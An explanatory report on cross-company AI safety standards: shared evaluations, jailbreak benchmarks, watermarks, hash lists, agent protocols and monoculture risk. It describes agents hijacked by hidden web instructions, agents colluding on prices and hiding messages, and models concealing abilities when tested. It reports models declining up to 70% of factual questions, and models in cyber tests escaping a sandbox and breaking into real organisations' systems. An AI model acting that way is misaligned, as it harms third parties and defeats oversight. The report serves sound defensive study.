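The number of tasks also matters. If a model succeeds on 60% of such tasks in the long run, it would complete fewer than half the tasks in about 17% of ten-task tests and about 2% of 100-task tests.

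Differences in how hard developers try to bring out a model's abilities have affected real assessments. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic (2026) still believed it had probably not underestimated its models by much. But another company that used those techniques could have reported a higher capability for an equally able model. Google addresses the problem by giving its models tools and extra computing power during tests, and by allowing for outsiders who may try harder than its own testers.

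A shared test should also measure capability separately from protection. In the table, the effort row covers what a model could do without safeguards, and the budget row covers how hard it is to get past them. If the two were combined, a developer could present a model's failure to break into a network as strong protection when the model only lacked the skill. The developer would then be unprepared when the next version became more capable.

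The pass mark is the hardest part to agree on, because it depends on judging how much risk people should have to bear. METR has written sample language for one possible limit on cyber capabilities, which treats a model as unacceptable if it can carry out attacks as large and sophisticated as a national government's, without human help and for no more than it would cost to hire people to do it. Developers don't have to adopt this wording, but it includes a cost that testers could estimate. Developers could also use the same test before agreeing on a pass mark, as long as they published their scores.

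### What developers and testers have tried

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four models' safeguards and published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard lists common jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that a frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI chose only attacks that other developers' products already resist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that before then, laboratories usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which showed progress but not how the model ranked against competitors.

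The Minimal Standard specifies most of what a safeguard test needs, including which attacks to use, which requests to try and who runs the test. In the tests published with it, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken cheaply, while those on the other two models withstood the attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public contracts, but its announcement doesn't name any developer that has agreed to meet it.

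The severity framework for cyber jailbreaks from Anthropic and its partners gives companies a common way to grade an attack after somebody has found it. That could stop one developer from calling a jailbreak serious while another calls it trivial. But a company may have few severe jailbreaks on record because its safeguards are strong or because it barely looked, so comparing companies' records also requires them to have searched equally hard.

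In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more false answers. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse.

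The accuracy results show how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose one model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 70, while another answers 50 correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. If only correct answers count, the second model leads 50 to 25. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first leads 20 to 10. OpenAI and Anthropic did not claim their exercise was an exact comparison. It was useful mainly because each company's models were examined by people with different assumptions and no reason to flatter them.

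MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, built something closer to a shared test. The first full version of its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, used thousands of prompts in 12 categories of harm and graded chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent". No model in the first published results earned the top grade. Most of the grades are relative to a set of reference models, so a chatbot graded "Good" is about as safe as those models and could still be unsafe. AILuminate also mostly tested ordinary requests, and a model that does well on those may still fail against a determined attacker.

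Using the same model and task is not enough to make test results comparable. When the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, they found that small differences in method could change the results. This is a good reason for institutes to run such trials before anyone makes a test compulsory.

### When a shared test stops working

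Once a test is public, developers can train for it. A filter trained on a published list of 1,000 jailbreaks might block all of them but miss a slightly reworded version of each. The developer would get a perfect score, but its users and their potential victims would be hardly any safer. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, because the list may end up in the training data by accident.

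FAR.AI reduces this problem by recombining attacks and keeping some of them secret. If each attack uses 3 out of 20 components, for example, there are 1,140 possible combinations. A developer could train against all 20 components, but this would do little damage because a model that resisted them in any combination would also be safer in real use.

A pass mark can also discourage companies from exceeding it. Suppose a standard requires that a jailbreak cost an attacker at least $1,000 to find. A company whose safeguards cost far more than that to break might decide to spend less on them. Attackers who can choose any model would still face a higher cost than before if the company with the weakest safeguards had to improve. The loss would be greater for a danger that only the model with the strongest safeguards poses, since attackers could not get the same help elsewhere. Publishing full scores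 as well as passes would give companies a reason to stay above the minimum. FAR.AI also plans to raise its standard as attacks and defences change.

Anthropic's experience is the best argument against specifying too much in advance. In 2024, it stopped committing to prespecified capability tests because they could miss new dangers or trigger restrictions too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. In 2026, it also stopped defining specific lists of safeguards for future models, having found such lists too rigid. A shared standard written in 2024 might have locked in the tests that Anthropic had good reason to abandon. But dropping fixed tests also made Anthropic's conclusions harder to compare with those of other developers.

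A flawed test can mislead an industry for years. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real faults in open-source software. It measures coding skill rather than safety, but leading developers used it as they might use a shared safety test, to compare their models on equal terms. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, with human reviewers who removed unsuitable problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's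 problems during training.

Bad checks make a capable model look worse than it is, while familiar problems make a model look better. These errors may not cancel out, particularly when comparing a model that has seen many of the answers with one that has seen few. If a cyber test had the same faults, a model might complete attacks that the scorer marked as failures, and every developer using the test could underestimate the danger. If developers used separate tests, one might notice what another missed.

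### Secret questions and outside testers

Testers can keep part of a test secret to help detect whether developers have trained for it. AILuminate has public prompts for practice and hidden ones for the official grade. If a model fails 2% of the public prompts and 15% of the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained for the test. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find because outsiders can't examine the hidden tasks and report problems such as a wrong scorer. A faulty task may stay in use until someone with access audits it. The tester could reduce this risk by having several experts check the hidden tasks and by publishing tasks when it retires them.

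Testers can also replace the tasks regularly, since a developer may keep a record of the hidden questions sent to its model. But if all the tasks change, nobody can tell whether a model improved or the new test was easier. A tester could replace 80 of 100 tasks each year and run both old and new models on the other 20, which would preserve some comparison over time as long as those 20 did not leak.

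New questions do not help if a model recognises that it is taking a test and behaves differently. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model may be hiding dangerous abilities. They also call for harder cyber tests and secure access for independent testers. Until researchers have better methods, a low score on a capability test is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

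An independent tester is harder for a developer to influence, but a separate company is not necessarily independent. Anthropic sets reasonable conditions for reviewers of its risk reports. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, should not depend entirely on AI developers for their income, and must be free to publish criticism. Anthropic requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, although the trust that oversees the company can request one at other times. The reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, so they would not necessarily run the same test on its competitors.

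For cyber misuse, an outside laboratory would need access to two versions of each company's model. It would use the version available to customers to test the safeguards, and a version with the safeguards switched off to test what the model can do without them. FAR.AI could rank safeguards with ordinary customer access, but measuring the model's capability without safeguards requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

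## Which safeguards must work across companies, and what makes companies adopt them?

Most safeguards that a developer builds into its own product, such as output filters, can work even if no other company adopts them. But a hidden mark in an AI-generated picture works only if other companies adopt it too, because the picture may leave the developer's product within seconds.

Companies need to agree when a safeguard has to pass a signal from one of them to another:

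| Safeguard | What one company can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Block harmful answers in its own product | Nothing, though attackers may switch models |
| Content mark | Recognise its own pictures | Recognising anyone else's |
| List of known abuse images | Block images it has already found | Blocking images that others have found |
| Withdrawing an AI agent's permissions | Stop the agent on its own servers | Stopping it everywhere else |

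### A signature and a watermark

One way to mark a picture is to attach a signed record to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, publishes the main open standard for such records. The software that makes the picture writes down which tool made it and how, computes a short fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record. Reading the record requires no secret, so a newspaper can use one program to read records from every company that follows the standard.

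The record is easy to lose, though. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. A watermark survives these changes better because the developer embeds it in the picture as a pattern too faint to see. It carries less information than a signed record, and only a suitable detector can find it. OpenAI now uses both on its images, so the watermark may still identify a picture that has lost its record.

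Text can carry a watermark too. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When Claude could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced.

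Suppose, to simplify, that each choice is between two equally good words. Text from any other source would match the key at about half of the choices. Now suppose someone edits a Claude text and it still matches at 70% of them. With 20 choices, an unrelated text would do at least that well about 6% of the time, which is far too often to accuse a student of cheating. With 200 choices, the chance is below one in 100 million. Code and factual passages offer fewer free choices, so they carry a weaker mark.

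### "No mark found"

Anthropic's key cannot identify text from another company's model, even if that company uses the same method with its own key. Adopting a common method therefore does not by itself let companies identify text from each other's models.

Suppose an editor checks 1,000 pictures. Of these, 400 are photographs, 300 were made with company A's AI tools, 200 with company B's, and 100 with an AI program that adds no mark. A perfect detector for A's marks would find 300, but 300 of the remaining 700 (43%) would still be AI-generated. If the detector could also read B's marks, the number would fall to 100 of the remaining 500 (20%). Even then, a picture with no detected mark could be AI-generated, because people who run an open-weight image model on their own computer can often switch the marking off.

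Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector, now open to everyone, that reads marks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. According to OpenAI, its own public checker looks for signals associated with OpenAI's tools. It is therefore not designed to recognise a picture from Gemini, although ChatGPT and Gemini both use SynthID.

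Richardson and Kohli (2026) report in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that Google's scheme has marked over 100 billion images and videos, and that people have used SynthID checks in the Gemini app 50 million times. These are Google's own usage figures, and they do not measure how often the detector was right or whether its answer stopped anyone from believing a fake.

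### What Europe now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. Providers that breach the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026).

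The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers companies a voluntary way to comply. It generally requires signatories to use both a signed record and a watermark for pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text has nowhere to keep a record, so a watermark is enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a drafting co-chair's view that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

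The Code acknowledges that interoperability standards exist so far only for signed records. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of several ways. They can adopt a common method for sending a file to the right detector and interpreting its result, or put a public marker in each file that shows which detector to use. They can also build a joint detector that any other signatory may join, or find another solution that works about as well.

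With ten separate detectors, an editor might have to upload a suspicious picture ten times. A signpost to the right detector would cut that to one upload, unless somebody had deleted it. A joint detector would need only one upload even without a signpost, but the companies would have to trust each other with technical details or agree on someone to run it.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the part of the Code on marking (European Commission, 2026). SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Apple and NVIDIA were not on the list. The law also applies to companies that have not signed, but they have to show in some other way that their marks meet its requirements.

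The rule already affects people outside Europe, though unevenly. Anthropic is introducing its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region, while OpenAI announced text marking only for the EU. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warns that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are meant to help. That is a good argument against showing users five different labels, but it applies less to letting five companies' detectors work together.

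### Lists of known abuse images

Online platforms have shared safety signals about child sexual abuse images for much longer. They cannot lawfully pass the images around, so they share *hashes*, short codes computed from the images. A *perceptual* hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes.

PDQ, an open-source method from Meta, turns each picture into a hash of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places, and platforms commonly count a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. An analyst confirms that an image is illegal and adds its hash to a list, such as the one kept by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. Platforms compare the hash of each new upload with the list and can block and report any match. They can use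 different software as long as they use the same kind of hash.

Shared lists work well because much of the material is old. When Meta examined the content it had reported to NCMEC in two months of 2020, over 90% was the same as, or very similar to, content it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half. Microsoft also helped by making PhotoDNA, the hash it developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, free for qualifying organisations.

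Participation remains uneven. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023, and roughly 85% came from Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. That share partly reflects the platforms' size, but many smaller services report little or nothing. Reports also count detections, including repeated copies, so they are a poor measure of how many children the system protected.

A terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, tested a similar list in 2019. Facebook says it removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload. So about 300,000 copies got onto the site before Facebook removed them. People had cropped, re-recorded and re-edited the video, and Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies.

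AI developers can use hash lists to remove known abuse images from their training data. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used hash matching and other methods to find abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Hash lists can't identify newly generated images, so developers need other safeguards, such as classifiers, until somebody finds each new image and adds its hash.

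### What an open filter does not bring with it

A company that lacks the money or skill to build a classifier can download one. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Companies can use either model to sort text into harmful and harmless without sending it to Meta or OpenAI. Llama Guard 3 uses categories of harm from MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, so two companies that use it can at least mean the same thing by a label. Users of gpt-oss-safeguard write their own policy, which the model uses to classify each message.

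Companies that download a safety filter get the ability to classify. They still have to decide what to prohibit, how certain the filter must be before it blocks something, and who will examine the difficult cases. They don't get the developer's account records, which might show that one person had asked 40 suspicious questions that week. A copy downloaded in 2025 also doesn't account for attacks discovered in 2026 unless the developer updates the filter and the company installs the update.

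The same filter can perform very differently in a new product. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a service where one request in ten is harmful, 91% of its alarms are correct. On a homework helper where one in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% are. The homework company might reasonably raise the threshold for flagging a request or add a second check, but its safeguard would then differ from the one it downloaded. Companies that leave the filter unchanged may all miss the same kinds of harmful requests.

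An open filter is useful even if only one company adopts it. Other companies benefit indirectly if attackers find fewer weak models, but the filter doesn't alert them to attacks. Interoperability would also require something like a common format for reporting what the filter blocked.

### Agents from different companies

AI agents increasingly need to use other companies' systems. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents communicate with each other. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source projects, now hosts both.

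Suppose a traveller's agent wants to book a room through a hotel's agent. Under A2A, the hotel publishes an "agent card" describing what its agent can do and how to log in. The hotel can sign the card so that others can detect a forgery. The traveller's agent then presents a token, a digital pass that might allow one booking of up to €300, and the hotel checks it before accepting the booking.

Identity and permission do not establish that an agent is safe. The traveller's agent may have read a web page earlier in which an attacker had hidden instructions. If it follows them, it is working for the attacker, even though its identity is genuine and its pass is still valid.

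If an agent is hijacked, its developer must be able to withdraw its pass. If passes last an hour and hotels check only the expiry time, a hijacked agent that makes a booking every ten seconds could make up to 360. If every hotel acted on a cancellation within one minute, it could make about six. But if the agent found one hotel that ignored cancellations, it could send all its bookings there, so withdrawing permissions is close to a weakest-link problem.

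MCP borrows its permission system from OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, but using that system was optional in the November 2025 version of MCP. MCP and A2A had messages for tasks that failed or were cancelled, but no common way to warn other companies that an agent had been hijacked. In 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, finished a general standard for telling other services that a session is no longer safe. Agent developers could build on that standard.

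Standards specific to agents are still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on them, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on agents' identities and permissions. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but according to Uuk, the Commission considers the Act's existing definitions broad enough to cover them.

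### Safe alone, unsafe together

Good identity checks would not prevent every problem between agents. Suppose one agent is allowed to read a company's confidential files but cannot send anything outside. Another, from a different developer, is allowed to send emails but cannot read the files. Each passes its own safety test. If the first can ask the second to "send this summary to our supplier", together they can leak a document that neither could leak alone. A restriction that stays attached to the document would stop this, provided both developers' systems recognized the same label for "confidential".

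Agents can also cause harm without exceeding their permissions. Suppose two shops let agents set the price of an item that costs them 4. If both charge 10, they split 100 customers and earn 300 each per day. A shop that cuts its price to 9 gets all the customers and earns 500 that day, but the other shop responds, and from the next day both charge 5 and earn 50. Over ten days, a shop earns 3,000 by keeping its price at 10 and 950 by cutting it. Each agent can learn to keep the price high without sending the other a message, so customers pay 10 instead of 5 even though both agents do what their owners asked.

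*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of single agents cannot detect this kind of drift. It cites experiments in which language-model agents divided markets between themselves without being told to. It also warns that agents might hide messages in prices, timing or product descriptions. It proposes governing the whole group while it operates, with a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, how evidence is kept and what penalties follow.

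The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. The pricing example requires only two AI agents that are good at making a profit, even if neither is deceptive. But the remedy requires somebody to run the map and see enough of both shops' activity to enforce it. If each developer keeps its own logs in its own format, they may not notice that the two agents always raise prices together. Sharing the logs could reveal the pattern to a regulator, but it could also help the shops collude if they saw each other's plans.

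### Why nobody wants to join first

Suppose joining a shared scheme costs a company 5 and brings it 2 for each other company that joins. If n companies take part, each gains 2(n − 1) − 5. A company that joins alone loses 5, two companies lose 3 each, three lose 1 each, and four gain 1 each. So no company wants to join first, even though four that joined together would all be better off.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) studies *network externalities*, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use compatible products. In their model, expectations can decide the outcome. If companies expect a scheme to stay small, they don't join, and it stays small.

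Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner added a qualification in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). If companies choose one after another and know that they all want the change, the first can move safely because it foresees that the others will follow. Doubt about the others can stop it from moving. In the example with four companies, if the first thinks each of the other three is 80% likely to follow, it expects 2.4 followers and a gain of 2 × 2.4 − 5 = −0.2, so it stays out. At 90%, it expects a gain of 0.4 and joins.

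Large companies may also have less reason than small ones to connect their schemes. If six companies share one scheme and two share another, connecting the schemes brings each of the six an extra benefit of 2 × 2 = 4, and each of the two an extra 2 × 6 = 12. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even when it would be good overall. Google, however, has invited competitors to use SynthID, perhaps partly because this makes the marks compatible while leaving Google with the most useful detector.

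### A law, a large customer or a converter

Outsiders can start a scheme by changing what a company gains from joining:

| Change | Gain from joining alone, compared with staying out | Other members needed before joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 3 |
| A fine of 6 for staying out | 1 | 0 |
| A contract worth 6 to each company that joins | 1 | 0 |
| A free tool that cuts the cost of joining to 1 | −1 | 1 |

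A law can have this effect without binding every company. If it makes four out of ten companies join, a fifth gains 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 by joining, so the rest will want to join as well. If it binds only two, a third would lose 1 by joining, so no more will join. A large customer can have the same effect by paying extra in its contracts with companies that join. If the costs and benefits recur every year, then once four companies have joined, each still gains 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 by staying, even if the customer stops paying extra.

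A free converter can save schemes that are too small to survive on their own. Suppose six companies have split into two incompatible groups of three. Each company can read signals from only two others, so it loses 1 (2 × 2 − 5 = −1). If a converter lets each group read all of the other's signals, each company gains 5 (2 × 5 − 5 = 5). If the converter loses half of the signals between the groups, each company gains only 2. Moving to a single standard would then be worth another 3 to each company, but they would not switch if it cost them 4 each. Farrell and Saloner's 1992 article on converters examined the danger that an imperfect converter can weaken the pressure to agree on a better standard.

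All of this assumes that the companies themselves benefit, but an AI company that marks its pictures mostly helps newspapers, voters and people whose faces appear in fakes. If each additional member brings a company only 0.5 instead of 2, even ten companies that join together lose 0.5 each. Such a scheme needs a continuing legal duty or customers who keep paying for it, because a push at the start will not keep it going. Anthropic gives compliance with the AI Act as its reason for watermarking Claude's text, which fits this account. OpenAI's decision to adopt SynthID for images in May 2026 is harder to interpret, because it came before the duty began but after the EU had passed the law.

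Companies adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without any legal duty to do so. OpenAI and Google announced support within five months of its release, because a tool that works with every agent is easier to sell. A signal for stopping hijacked agents has less commercial appeal. Standards writers might still get companies to adopt it by making support for the signal a condition of connecting, since companies want the sales that connecting brings.

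### Stuck with a poor standard

Once everyone has adopted a standard, the same incentives can keep a bad one in place. Suppose ten companies belong to a scheme that gives each one 2 a year for every other member, or 18 in total. A better scheme would give each one 3 for every other member, or 27, but switching has a one-time cost of 5. If all ten switched, each would get 22 in the first year and 27 a year after that. But a company that switched alone would lose 5 that year instead of gaining 18. A company gains from switching within the first year only if at least five of the other nine have already switched.

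The 1982 email standard did not check whether senders were who they claimed to be, so fraudsters could easily pose as someone else. Engineers later published several ways to check, but many senders did not use them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring them from anyone sending bulk mail to their users, and Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail that year. The companies receiving the mail had enough power to change what senders did. A large social network could similarly require marks on AI-generated pictures, or show unmarked ones to fewer people, though it would need a way to avoid restricting ordinary photographs.

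The European Code tries to let companies move away from a poor standard. A company may replace the current combination of marking techniques with a different technique, even a single one, if it can prove that the replacement works at least as well. That proof is supposed to rest on recognised benchmarks, but these do not exist yet, so for now companies may rely on their own documented tests. A company that replaces its detector must also make sure the new one can still read the old marks. This requirement is sensible, but it makes any change more expensive. Nobody can recall the 100 billion images and videos that already carry SynthID. If somebody learned to forge the mark, detectors would still have to read it on all those files, but could not tell from the mark alone whether it was genuine.

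## Could a shared safeguard make every system fail at once?

A forged watermark that fooled every company's detectors would be a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at the same time because they share a component, method or supplier. The risk of such failures is the strongest objection to sharing safeguards. Private safeguards differ, so an attack or mistake that defeats one may leave the others intact.

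### From Windows to hiring software

Computer security specialists had a similar argument about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this a monoculture, like a region where every farmer grows the same crop. The Nimda and Slammer worms could spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. A spare Windows computer helps when a disk breaks but doesn't protect against a worm that can reach both machines. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted more than one operating system in use. The trade association that published their report had long warned about Microsoft's monopoly, though it said the seven specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

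A computer worm spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to type a jailbreak into each chatbot. The comparison with worms fits AI agents better. If agents share a weakness, a web page with hidden instructions could hijack every one of them that reads it, and a hijacked agent could pass the instructions on to others.

A shared system can also do harm without any attack. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when everyone screening job or loan applicants adopts the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the one each used before. If two employers use the same ranking, an applicant it wrongly puts last is rejected by both. If they use separate rankings, the second employer may still hire that applicant.

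Something similar can happen with safeguards. Suppose a fraudster needs a chatbot to write a scam email and an email provider to deliver it. If each company has its own filter that stops 90% of scams, and their misses are unrelated, 1% get past both. If both switch to the same better filter, which stops 95%, 5% get past both because the second check repeats the first.

### Five developers and one attack

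Suppose five developers each have a safeguard that fails against a given attack with a probability of 10%. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model is open to the attack is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five are open is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five install the same safeguard, they stand or fall together:

| | Five independent safeguards | One common safeguard |
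|---|---|---|
| At least one model open | 41% | 10% |
| At least three open | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five open | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number open | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the weakest-link case, someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model whose safeguard fails. A shared safeguard cuts this person's chance of success from 41% to 10%.

If an attack stops one developer's AI agents, a hospital group that runs its appointments through them can switch to another developer's, but not if the attack stops all five developers' agents at once. Sharing a safeguard raises the chance of that from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

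If harm adds up across companies, sharing a safeguard doesn't change the expected harm, because an average of 0.5 models are open either way. But damage often grows faster than the number of failures, because emergency services and repair teams run out of people. If damage grows with the square of the number of open models, the expected damage is 0.7 with independent safeguards and 2.5 with a shared one.

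The 10% for the common safeguard is also too optimistic if attackers concentrate on it. Suppose five attackers each have a 10% chance of breaking whatever safeguard they work on. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41% if each works on a different developer's private safeguard. It is also 41% if all five work on the common safeguard and their attempts are independent. The common safeguard then has no advantage against someone who needs any one model, and a single success opens all five models.

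Defenders can concentrate their efforts on a shared safeguard too. If the five developers pooled their budgets and cut each attacker's chance to 3%, the chance that the common safeguard breaks would be 14%, well below 41%. They could also repair it once for everybody. Sharing therefore makes more sense when the developers combine their efforts than when four of them install the fifth one's filter and stop working on it.

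### How alike are the models already?

The 1 in 100,000 figure holds only if the failures are independent, and they probably are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even models that appear independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

Researchers can study shared failures by looking at questions that two models both get wrong. If a question has one right answer and three wrong ones, two models that choose among the wrong answers at random will pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often models agree when both are wrong. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often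 than chance. A company that buys from three providers may therefore have less protection than it would from three models that fail independently.

There is also some evidence on security failures, which are different from wrong answers to exam questions. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the kinds of behaviour in which five models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral failed. For each pair of models, both failed in about half to two thirds of the regions where at least one did. The pair with the most overlap was a Meta model and a Mistral model. This doesn't mean that half of all attacks work on both models in a pair, because two models can fail in the same region on different prompts.

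*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how few attacks are enough to break most of the available models. Its score is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. Suppose the aim is to break 17 out of 20 models. If one attack breaks all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. A low score means the models share weaknesses, even if each looks fairly strong when tested alone.

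The researchers first tried this on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups of programs with different designs and training scored higher than groups that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" model. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell substantially. The success rate of attacks on single programs did not change to match, so an ordinary robustness test would have missed the drop.

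Developers often train language models on answers from a stronger model, a practice called *distillation*. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, which come from two other companies. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate that groups of models become collectively less robust after being distilled from R1 or from a Claude Opus model. The attackers in their study have full access to the models' internals, so the result applies more directly to open-weight models than to closed ones. Still, it suggests that different companies' models can come to share a weakness even if the companies never agreed to share a safeguard.

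However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way can break on different jailbreaks. A shared method may therefore produce less uniform safeguards than the example of five developers assumes.

Whether models overlap too much also depends on how much overlap one expected. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree often only because some questions are hard for everybody. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70%, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. The actual figure would be 66%, even if nothing connected the models.

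Attacks vary in strength, just as questions vary in difficulty. Of the 500 expert attacks in FAR.AI's test, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 178 attacks would have worked on both, though given these totals the overlap could be anywhere from 116 to 231. An overlap of, say, 220 could mean that the models share a flaw, or only that some of the attacks were very strong. An attacker could exploit both models either way, but replacing a shared component would help only if the flaw were shared.

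### One testing firm and four developers

In 2026, AI companies had a common-mode failure in how they tested their models. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, runs simulated break-ins to find out how well new models can hack. Models from four developers left its simulations and broke into real organisations' systems.

The developers have given their own accounts. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI published a post (2026). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports Meta's statement, and *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Google's.

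| Company | Made public in 2026 | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations over six test runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Exploited a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or exposed passwords |

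Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all say that a misconfiguration gave their models internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI add that their models had been told they had no access, and so mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Google confirmed that its case happened in a test run by Irregular, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

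Irregular accepts that the fault was in its test environment. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that an engineering team invented a company name for a simulation without noticing that it matched a real web address. Internet access was on by mistake, and a few models targeted the real company. Irregular says all the disclosures stem from one underlying issue in a "single evaluation scenario".

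Anthropic's account doesn't quite fit that description. Anthropic reports that its three incidents came from different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. All three involved an open internet connection, which makes the connection a better candidate for the shared fault than the matching name.

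Several other incidents from the same months had different causes. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed environment. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own test, and some went beyond the test's limits. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) also treats both cases as separate from Irregular's. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, but ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) does not establish whether Irregular was involved.

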